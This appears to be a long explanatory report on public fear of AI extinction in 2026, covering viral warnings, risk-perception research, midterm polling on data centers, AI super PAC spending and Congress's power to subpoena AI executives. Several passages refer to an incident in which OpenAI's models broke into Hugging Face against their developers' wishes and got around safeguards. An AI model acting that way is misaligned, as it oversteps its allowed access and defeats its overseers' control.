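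Bannon hosts *War Room*, a talk show popular with Trump's supporters. By signing the October statement, he showed them that they could oppose superintelligence and still support the president. He doesn't seem to have persuaded many of them, because polls show that conservatives are about as concerned about extinction as they were in 2023. Their concern might have fallen without Bannon and Beck, given Trump's enthusiasm for AI, but no poll can test that.

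### Why did Coxon's post spread so far?

By September 9, Axios reported more than 115 million views of Coxon's post. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, in which he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly one million within 48 hours. Lichtenberg, the source of these figures, also describes the views of Coxon's post as over 100 million accounts, but one account can view a post several times. A view also doesn't mean that anyone read the post to the end or agreed with it. Still, Coxon's post drew about 19 times as many views as Leike's resignation, which is too big a gap to dismiss.

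Lichtenberg attributes the spread mainly to timing. When Hinton left Google, data centers were not a political issue. Opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by summer governors of both parties who had welcomed data centers were moving to pause or restrict them. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. A person angry about electricity bills has a reason to believe the worst about AI companies, even though a data center's power use has no bearing on whether a future system could escape control.

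Sharma's resignation came as that shift was beginning, and his message was also much vaguer than Coxon's. He wrote that the "world is in peril" from a "whole series of interconnected crises", including bioterrorism, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*. Coxon named a culprit, an outcome and a deadline. He also posted seven weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, and his colleagues confirmed what he said. Any of these differences could have mattered, but we can't tell which did from one viral post.

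Luck may also have mattered. Lichtenberg cites the availability cascade, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible when they hear it often, so they repeat it, and others hear it more. An early push from an algorithm or a popular account can start a cascade. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against what he said.

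### Social amplification and dread

Roger Kasperson and colleagues developed a broader theory in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause great public alarm. Most people learn about a hazard from scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and friends rather than from direct experience. Kasperson and colleagues call these sources "amplification stations" because each can strengthen or weaken parts of the message. Alarm tends to grow with the volume of information, public disputes between experts, dramatic presentation and powerful symbolic associations. People's reactions can then lead to lawsuits, new regulations and other effects far from the original event.

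The events of 2026 fit this description well. Colleagues, television producers and politicians passed on a researcher's post, and several of them made it simpler or more dramatic. People also had plenty of symbols of AI to draw on. When the research firm Engagious told focus groups about the Hugging Face breach that summer, participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

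The theory describes an alarm afterward better than it predicts one. The July letter had over a thousand signatories, famous names and a public dispute, and it came only a week after a dramatic incident, yet Coxon's post was the one that reached the wider public. Kasperson and colleagues don't say how much weight each factor has, so almost any result would be compatible with their account.

The term "amplification" does not imply that the public's fear is exaggerated. A researcher can judge whether people are overreacting to an industrial chemical by comparing their alarm with measured deaths, but no such measurement exists for extinction from AI. The public may be too frightened now, or it may have been too calm for decades while its usual sources of information played down the danger, a process Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation.

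In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that people's ratings of dozens of hazards mostly followed two patterns. The first, which he called dread, covered how far people feel they lack control over a hazard and whether its harm could be catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. The second covered how unfamiliar the hazard is, including whether it is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more dread a hazard caused, the more people wanted the government to regulate it strictly. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths much more closely than the public's did.

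Polls show that people worry less about extinction from AI than about deepfakes or job losses. Slovic's findings suggest the reverse, because extinction from AI has nearly every feature on his lists. The likely reason for the difference is that his respondents rated things they knew to exist, such as handguns, pesticides and reactors. Many Americans are not sure that an AI capable of killing everyone is possible, and even a dreadful disaster can cause little worry if it seems fictional.

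Slovic also argued that an accident matters partly as a signal, which better explains the reaction to the Hugging Face breach. A train crash may kill many people and change little because people understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can cause far greater alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The breach killed nobody, but it gave people a reason to think that an AI system could act against its developers' wishes.

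### Which messages change minds?

Experiments show that reading about AI as an extinction threat makes people take the threat more seriously, at least for a few minutes. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others saw headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none.

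The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. When the researchers used a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing many hypotheses. A few headlines therefore have a small effect, and hundreds over a month might or might not have a larger one.

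Hoes and Gilardi were mainly testing a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, and they found no consistent sign of this. Whichever headlines they saw, participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential risks. But they rated the impact of both about the same, so they were probably not really picturing the end of humanity.

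Longer texts seem to have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read articles about AI. Most participants read neutral explanations, some of which used human-like language such as "think" and "make decisions". This wording had little or no effect. But the views of the 97 people who read three articles about catastrophic risks shifted substantially. Participants answered the second survey right after reading, so it is unknown whether the change lasted.

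Live argument may also be most persuasive to people new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is a survey of 89 people at a Harvard talk on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and newcomers' views changed most. People who attend such a talk are unusually willing to listen, and the survey had no comparison group.

Making people worry is different from getting them to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best. Extinction came last of six themes, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

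Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and pay more attention to dangers that resemble something in their own lives. They work for organizations that run or study campaigns on AI, which gives them practical experience and a stake in the strategy they recommend. The method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. The test took place nine months before the Hugging Face disclosure, when the danger was far more hypothetical.

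Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that learning about the Hugging Face breach made AI risk, which had sounded like fearmongering, believable. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservative and liberal participants turned a dial to show their reactions to messages about AI risk. In late July, they heard that they should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the breach. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified.

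This was not a controlled experiment, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an acknowledgment that the subject sounds like science fiction. It also published no scores. But the result makes sense. People who distrust technology executives have little reason to believe their predictions. They have more reason to believe OpenAI's account of what its own models did, since it described something that had already happened and was embarrassing to admit.

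Engagious also found that participants supported specific safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The extinction warning may therefore do more to make the subject feel urgent than to create support for regulation.

### Do the insiders mean it?

Critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors or win favorable rules. They call seeking such rules "building a moat," because large companies can afford to comply and small ones can't. The Next Web notes that critics make this charge against every safety letter from the big laboratories, and that nobody has proved it.

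Companies do exaggerate their products' abilities. O'Brien describes an OpenAI researcher who claimed in 2025 that ChatGPT had solved open mathematical problems, when it had found the answers in existing publications. That example is still a good reason to check what companies claim, but it has become a weak reason to dismiss the technology. In July 2026, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that AI was making "frontier math breakthroughs".

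The marketing theory does not fit Coxon well. He told Axios that Anthropic shares vest after six months and that he left after four, before he owned any. Leike and other well-known figures who left earlier had mostly worked long enough to keep their shares. Fortune (2026) argued that giving up the Anthropic shares protects Coxon from the accusation that he stands to make millions. He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so the protection is incomplete, but a post accusing OpenAI of recklessness is unlikely to raise their value.

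Hubinger and Marks still work at Anthropic, which has since moved toward selling shares to the public and made a filing on October 26. Employees with equity now have a direct interest in what investors think, but an extinction warning doesn't obviously help them. Hubinger said publicly that his company was not clearly on track to control the technology it is racing to build, which seems unlikely to help sell shares. But investors might hear only that Anthropic expects to build something enormously powerful.

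Official alarm about AI had recently led to restrictions on the largest companies' newest products, which hurt the firms that would supposedly benefit from government action. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

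The industry's lobbying doesn't follow a single plan either. Trippenbach and colleagues point to several political action committees that aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" the same day Meta's own chief scientist signed the July letter. Still, the moat theory could be right about particular companies. If a rule slowed everyone equally, today's leaders would stay ahead, which may be one reason Anthropic and OpenAI could both endorse the letter.

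Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a simpler objection to the signatories: "It is their company. They could just stop." Marks attributes their decision to continue to commercial incentives and fear of worse competitors. Marks is candid about the money, but the explanation is also convenient, since every company in a race can use it. People can sincerely believe that something is dangerous and continue because they think stopping alone would achieve nothing, so the signatories' behavior doesn't prove that they are lying. It does suggest that they find the risk tolerable, or at least no worse than leaving the field to others.

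Agreement among Anthropic's staff is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the company has always presented itself as unusually worried about safety and so attracts people who already share that worry. Marks said that senior employees are more concerned, but that may be because of what they have seen or because more worried people joined earlier.

Some of the warnings came from people outside the industry, who have less commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. Bengio is a professor in Montreal, and Stuart Russell, another prominent AI scientist who signed the October statement, teaches at Berkeley. Mullen and the evangelical leaders have no AI models to sell. However, Russell defended the statement by saying that AI could cause extinction "according to its developers", and Sanders relies on the same source. Bengio and Hinton can judge the technical argument themselves, but many of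 the people who spread the warning in 2025 and 2026 were trusting the insiders.

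## How does public fear reach members of Congress?

Fear of AI can reach members of Congress through votes, campaign money, and direct contact from constituents and advocacy groups. In the November 2026 elections, only about 1% to 3% of voters ranked AI or data centers (the large buildings full of computers that run AI) as their top issue. Many more gave the subject some weight, but they were probably thinking mostly about data centers rather than extinction. Members may still act on the fear because they expect it to matter in later elections.

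### Did people vote on AI?

NBC News polled voters about AI and data centers twice within a few weeks and got very different answers. In its October poll, 3% called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In its November 3 exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were at least a major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a review of the year's polls and local votes. The lowest figure came from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, after the election. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

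| Survey | Question (paraphrased) | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | How much did AI and data centers matter in your vote for Congress? | Crucial 23%, major 33% | Lundry |
| AP Voter Poll | How important were AI data centers to your vote? | Crucial, about 25% | Lundry |
| TrueDot.ai, first half of sample | How much did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote? | A lot or some, 57% | Lundry |
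| TrueDot.ai, second half of sample | Did those positions influence your vote at all? If so, how much? | Influenced, 33% | Lundry |
| TrueDot.ai | Which of 15 issues is most important in your vote? | Data centers, 3% | Lundry |
| NBC News, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | AI data centers, 3% | Reason |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | AI, 1% | Mills |

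The exit poll let voters rate each issue separately, so they didn't have to choose between AI and other issues. Of those voters, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Including the 56% for AI and data centers, the average voter gave that rating to nearly four of the five issues. A question that allows only one answer has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't distinguish a person who ranks AI second from one who never thinks about it.

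TrueDot's experiment shows how much wording alone can affect poll answers. In late October, the firm surveyed 1,952 registered voters, split at random into two halves. It asked one half directly how much data centers influenced their vote, which makes it easy to report some influence. The other half could first say that data centers had no influence, and many did. The results differed by 24 points, whereas chance would rarely produce a difference of more than four or five points between groups of this size.

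OpenAI paid for that survey and presumably wants data centers to matter little to voters. But NBC also got 3%, and a random split works the same way whoever pays for it. AI or data centers were probably the top issue for very few voters and had some influence on perhaps a third. None of these questions mentioned extinction, so the share who voted mainly out of fear of it must be tiny.

### Did the issue help Democrats?

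Campaigns and their supporters spent $311 million on advertisements that mentioned AI data centers, in 137 races across 42 states. Democrats accounted for $234 million of that. These figures come from the tracking firm AdImpact and appear in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The total overstates spending on the issue itself, because an advertisement can mention data centers but be mainly about something else, such as electricity prices.

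Some candidates who campaigned against data centers won major races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

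It is hard to give the issue much credit for those wins, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes an electorate exhausted and exasperated by President Trump. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but Democrats were already more likely to oppose them. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed having a data center in their community.

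Reason acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, which left Democrats less to attack. Campaigns may also have advertised most in difficult races. Either explanation could be true, so the comparison doesn't show that the message failed.

### What do votes against data centers say about extinction?

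Local ballot measures produced the most lopsided results of the night. Voters sided with limits on data centers in 40 of 41 contests, according to a count for the election reference site Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that would have supported them. Lundry's tracker covered more measures and recorded 46 of 47 for the restrictive side. In the one exception, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a rule requiring extra review of large industrial projects.

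Many of these communities were voting because a developer wanted to build there or because residents had organized against it, so they are not a random sample of the country. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected signatures to challenge four rezoning decisions. About 80% voted to overturn them, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. The 47 contests drew roughly 260,000 votes in total, very few compared with the national electorate.

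National polls confirm that the opposition is broad, though. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that in May, 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area and 48% strongly opposed one. The public had been evenly split as recently as September 2025, according to a poll cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

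Little of this opposition seems to come from fear of extinction. A system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous if it ran on computers in another state, so people who oppose data centers for that reason should oppose them everywhere. But in a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40% opposed data centers nationally, 52% in New Jersey, and 65% in their own town. The 25-point rise must come mostly from local objections. Lundry found a similar pattern on the ballot, where the restrictive side averaged 81% when towns asked residents whether they wanted data centers and 51% on procedural rules that didn't mention them.

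Researchers disagree about which local objection matters most. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the leading worry at 23%, ahead of harms from AI at 15%. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) describes Harvard polling suggesting that people care more about what a data center would do to life in their community than about electricity prices. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment also rose to about 53% in 2026, from 41% a year earlier, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026).

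Many people also want AI development to continue but don't want data centers near them. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of home, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

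General unease about AI probably adds to the local objections. Shortly before Jones reported 70% opposition to an "AI data center", Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters about "a new data center" in their community, and 49% were in favor. The two polls questioned different groups of people, so the word "AI" may explain only part of the gap. According to Mills, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily also thinks wider anxieties about AI shaped how people saw data centers. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would increase surveillance. These remarks show distrust of the technology and its owners, which is very different from expecting AI to kill everyone.

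### How much did campaign money matter?

Most of the money meant to influence AI policy came from people with a stake in the industry, so it does a poor job of conveying public fear to Congress. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate that spending with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts their total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

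Two networks dominated this spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

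The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state legislator running in that primary, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. These two figures, from Stan, add up to slightly more than Sledge's total of $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

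Both networks could find encouragement in that result. Leading the Future defeated Bores, its main target, which might frighten other legislators considering AI regulation. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain a friendly vote. Public First had a larger budget but could not save its candidate.

After June both networks became more cautious. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming. That is plausible, but lobbies also have a simpler reason to support candidates in safe seats, who are sure to win and will be in Congress to remember the help.

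Leading the Future's largest effort in a competitive general election was for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. Republicans were losing close races generally, so these losses are weak evidence about the role of AI. Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

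*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that the two networks' television and digital ads largely avoided discussing AI. A lobby confident that its case would persuade voters would presumably have made it. Because the ads avoided the subject, even heavy spending by Public First did little to tell voters why AI might be dangerous.

Other groups tried to make AI itself an election issue. Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, attacked candidates of both parties over their positions on AI, and the Democratic group Tomorrow Together ran advertisements against Republicans in four states. Guardrails Alliance also backed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan who wanted a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election but tied it to jobs and affordability, which voters already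 cared about.

### Calls, letters and briefings

Contact with constituents is the hardest channel to measure. Congressional offices record calls and letters but don't publish totals by subject, so most of the available counts come from campaign groups describing their own work. ControlAI, a London-based group that campaigns against superintelligence, reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that it had briefed more than 70 lawmakers in Britain. That figure doesn't cover Congress, and it measures access rather than influence, since a lawmaker can attend a briefing and take no action.

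The Future of Life Institute does its own count of signatures on its open letters, which people anywhere in the world can sign. A member of Congress can't tell from the total how many signatures came from voters in the district. A few personal letters from those voters would probably influence the member more, because writing one takes effort and someone who makes that effort may well vote based on the issue.

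Even a complete count of calls would not show how many callers feared extinction. Messages about jobs and children did best in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, so a sensible campaign would ask supporters to write about those subjects even if its organizers worried mainly about extinction.

A briefing that convinces one committee chair can matter more than thousands of emails. The House Democrats' private meeting and Senator Bernie Sanders's expert briefing came about a week after Coxon's resignation, before most of the September polls. This timing suggests that insiders' warnings and news coverage got lawmakers' attention faster than any measured change in public opinion could have.

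### Why do so few worried people vote on AI?

Voters can't choose a candidate's AI policy separately from the candidate's other policies. Someone who fears AI may also struggle to pay for groceries, and the candidate with the better plan for AI may have the worse plan for prices. For most people, high bills are an immediate problem, while extinction is a possibility with no known date. In TrueDot's survey, 38% wanted Washington to make the economy a priority in 2027, 27% chose grocery costs, and 10% chose data centers.

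Worry about AI also moves few votes when the candidates seem alike. Suppose that 70 of every 100 voters are worried about AI, but only three would choose a candidate because of it. If two of the three already support the candidate who promises stricter rules, that promise gains one vote, or none if the opponent makes it too. In 2026 many Republicans turned against data centers, and *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that many Americans trusted neither party to handle data centers or AI.

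The way candidates describe a choice can also divide people who share a worry. In May, Napolitan News Service asked voters to choose between a candidate who would ban new data centers because of their energy and water use and one who would build them for the jobs and tax revenue. Voters split 41% to 42%. A member of Congress who supported strict limits on AI could expect opponents to talk about jobs or losing to China, and some worried voters would find that convincing.

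### Why might members act anyway?

Members of Congress also have to think about what voters may care about by the next election. The political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent opinion" for views that have little effect until an event or a campaign brings them out. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators therefore consider even voters who are paying no attention, and try to avoid decisions that a future opponent could use to make those voters angry.

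Husted's defeat shows how an opponent can turn a member's record against him. According to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, Husted had spent years recruiting data centers to Ohio, which looked like ordinary economic development at the time. By August 2026, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had reportedly called the issue an anchor around his neck in a memo. Brown may well have won without it, but other members will have noticed how quickly a political asset became material for attack ads.

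Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, took this as a sign of growing public resistance but told Mills that he had not seen either governor's private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so adjusting to public opinion does not guarantee reelection.

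Concern about extinction could grow in the same way, although that is a guess. Boudreau reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December but still far behind the cost of living. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* quotes an analyst who wondered whether a politician might use AI as an issue to become dominant in either party, as Trump did with trade. Fear of extinction lacks a target like data centers, which people could see and vote against in their own towns. A serious incident with an AI system might provide a similarly concrete one.

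Voters also seem willing to support action they don't demand. In the Cygnal poll that put AI last among reasons for voting, respondents ranked AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries for Democrats to crack down on. A member who supports a crackdown on them is therefore unlikely to lose many votes over it.

That gives members a reason to do something, though not necessarily much. A public letter or a hearing takes little time and gives members an answer if an opponent later asks what they did about AI. A binding law takes far more work and invites industry opposition. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, enough to pay for another campaign like the one against Bores.

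## Can Congress force AI executives to testify?

Congress can legally compel an AI executive to testify if a committee's majority party wants to. An executive who fights hard can still delay testifying for months or even years. As of December 5, 2026, no subpoena to the head of an AI laboratory over safety or extinction risk was publicly known, and the safety demands that made the news were only requests.

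### From a letter to contempt

Lawmakers can question an executive in several ways, only some of which are binding. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, based on the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026).

| Tool | Who can use it | What refusal can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Bad publicity |
| Invitation to testify | A committee, usually through its chair | Bad publicity, perhaps a subpoena |
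| Voluntary testimony or interview | A committee and a willing witness | The witness can stop at any time, but lying is a crime |
| Subpoena for documents | A committee majority or, under many committees' rules, the chair | Contempt |
| Subpoena for testimony | The same | Contempt |
| Deposition (a private interview under oath) | Nearly all House committees and some Senate ones | Contempt, if a subpoena backs it |
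| Contempt | A committee recommends it and, by custom, the full chamber votes | Prosecution or a lawsuit |

Most investigations never reach the bottom half of the table. Committees prefer voluntary cooperation because it is faster, and threatening a subpoena often works better than issuing one. In November 2026, House Republicans threatened to subpoena Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who then agreed to testify behind closed doors, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify*.

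An executive who appears voluntarily can still be prosecuted for lying. A willfully false statement in a committee investigation is a crime even without an oath, with a maximum sentence of five years. An executive who lies under oath can also be charged with perjury.

Staff lawyers can question a witness at length in a deposition, whereas a House member usually gets five minutes at a hearing. A deposition would probably reveal more about a subject like how an AI lab tests its models. But a hearing attracts far more attention, which the chair may want.

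### Who can issue a subpoena?

The House and Senate give subpoena power to their committees, not to individual members. A committee issues subpoenas by majority vote or through its chair. The majority party controls both, so the minority can't issue a subpoena on its own.

In 17 of 22 House committees, including Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, Oversight and Science, the chair can issue a subpoena without a committee vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026). Many of these chairs must notify or consult the ranking member first, but the ranking member can't block the subpoena.

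To issue a subpoena, Senate committee chairs usually need either the ranking member's agreement or a majority vote of the committee. The Commerce Committee chair can also issue one if the ranking member doesn't object within 72 hours. The chair of Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs can act alone after giving notice. A Senate ranking member can therefore usually delay a subpoena but can't block one that the whole majority supports.

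Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of Senate Commerce, tried to gain sole subpoena authority in 2025, according to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). The rules the committee adopted still give the ranking member a say in subpoenas. If Cruz had succeeded, a Democratic chair might have inherited that power in 2027, because committees usually change little when they adopt their rules for each new Congress.

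The minority's one useful move is to propose a subpoena in committee and make the majority vote on it in public. On September 2, 2026, an executive of the software company Oracle failed to appear before the House Veterans' Affairs Committee, which was examining a $17 billion increase in a health-records contract. The committee's rules require a vote on every subpoena. Maxine Dexter, an Oregon Democrat, moved to subpoena Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, and its chief executive, Mike Sicilia.

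The Republican chair recessed the hearing and pressed Democrats to withdraw the motion, according to House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats' *Subpoenas Served* (2026). The Democrats refused, and the committee approved the motion 19–0, which Graham's *House panel subpoenas Oracle heads over VA health record overhaul's ballooning costs* (2026) also reported. Few Republicans would have wanted to defend a vote to shield a contractor from questions about veterans' care. AI companies are unpopular enough that a similar motion against one might also pass.

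### What do the courts allow?

The Constitution doesn't mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court held unanimously in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that the power to compel testimony is part of the power to make laws. The case arose from a Senate inquiry into the Justice Department's conduct during the Teapot Dome oil scandal, when the attorney general's brother, a private citizen, refused to appear before the committee. The committee didn't need to be considering a bill, as long as Congress could legislate on the subject, as it clearly can on AI safety.

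*Watkins v. United States* (1957) set limits on Congress's power to compel testimony. John Watkins, a labor organizer, told a House committee about himself but refused to say whether certain other people had been Communists. The Supreme Court threw out his contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to its inquiry. The Court also warned Congress against investigating people merely to expose them.

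Under these rulings, a committee could ask an AI executive what the company's tests had shown about loss of control, but it would have a weak legal basis for asking about the executive's family. It must also stay within its jurisdiction, and it can't put anyone on trial. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, a committee could investigate the cause to write better rules, but not to decide whether anyone had committed a crime.

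An executive who thinks a subpoena is invalid generally can't ask a court to cancel it in advance. The executive has to refuse to comply, and can then raise the objection when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. Refusing is risky, which helps explain why so many witnesses negotiate instead.

### Trade secrets and self-incrimination

An AI company would probably object that the answers are trade secrets, but that is a weak legal defense. The Trade Secrets Act restricts disclosures by federal employees, and the Congressional Research Service found no sign in the act's legislative history that lawmakers meant it to cover Congress. Courts have also held that private parties can't withhold documents from Congress just because a law restricts public disclosure. Congress has generally taken the view that committees may choose whether to honor even attorney-client privilege, although a remark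 by the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) may cast some doubt on that.

Committees often compromise by accepting redacted documents or hearing sensitive testimony in private. They have a good reason to do so with AI, because a detailed account of how a model got around its safeguards could help someone do the same. But redactions and closed hearings would also leave the public knowing less about the risk.

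The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination is much stronger. Witnesses can refuse to give any answer they reasonably believe could help prosecute them, even if they deny doing anything wrong. It protects people rather than companies, so a laboratory would generally still have to hand over its records.

A committee can overcome the refusal with a court order that compels the testimony and bars prosecutors from using it against the witness. To seek the order, it needs a two-thirds vote of its members or a majority vote of the full chamber. The attorney general must get ten days' notice and can ask for another 20 days' delay. One party rarely holds two-thirds of a committee's seats, so the chair would normally need votes from the other party or a vote of the full chamber.

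### How long would it take?

Under the House Energy and Commerce Committee's current rules, the chair can subpoena an AI executive without a committee vote after consulting the ranking member, if possible 72 hours ahead. Suppose that in March 2027 a Democratic chair invites the chief executive of an AI laboratory to testify, and the company's lawyers spend three weeks offering a vice president instead. If the committee has kept those rules, the chair can then consult the ranking member and sign a subpoena for the chief executive.

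The subpoena sets a date, but lawyers often negotiate a later one. The Veterans' Affairs Committee served its subpoenas on September 14, and Sicilia testified 66 days later, on November 19, according to *Oracle leaders did not influence negotiations on overrun VA contract, CEO testifies* (Oliverio, 2026). Ellison was not due until December 10, 99 days after the committee's vote, according to *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* (Will, 2026). At that pace, the AI executive would testify under oath around June.

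If the executive doesn't show up, the committee can vote to recommend contempt, and a majority of the full House can then approve it. The case of Ralph de la Torre, who ran the hospital company Steward Health Care, shows how long this can take. The Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025) reports that the Senate's health committee subpoenaed him on July 25, 2024. His lawyers asked for a postponement, citing the company's bankruptcy. The committee's leaders refused, and he didn't appear. The committee voted for contempt measures on September 19, eight weeks after the subpoena, and the full Senate then unanimously held him in contempt. He sued the committee on September 30. In February 2025 the Research Service was still describing possible next steps.

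A finding of criminal contempt goes to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. Contempt is a misdemeanor punishable by up to one year in prison, and a conviction doesn't necessarily produce any testimony. The department declined to prosecute Merrick Garland, then the attorney general, after the House voted to refer him in 2024. A private executive doesn't have the protection of holding office, but in 2027 a Democratic House would be asking the Trump administration to prosecute someone in an industry the president has courted.

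The House could instead ask a federal court to order the executive to testify. House leaders can authorize such a lawsuit without a floor vote, and an executive who defied the court's order would risk contempt of court. But such lawsuits can be slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and didn't interview him until June 2021, after a settlement. Much of that fight was about whether courts should settle disputes between Congress and the executive branch, so a case against a company executive should go faster. Even so, appeals could last until January 2029, when that Congress ends and the House may have to reissue the subpoena.

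Each chamber can also send its sergeant at arms to arrest a witness, but neither seems to have used that power since the 1930s. Getting an executive to testify would probably take three or four months if they give in after receiving a subpoena, and well over a year if they go to court.

### What has such testimony produced?

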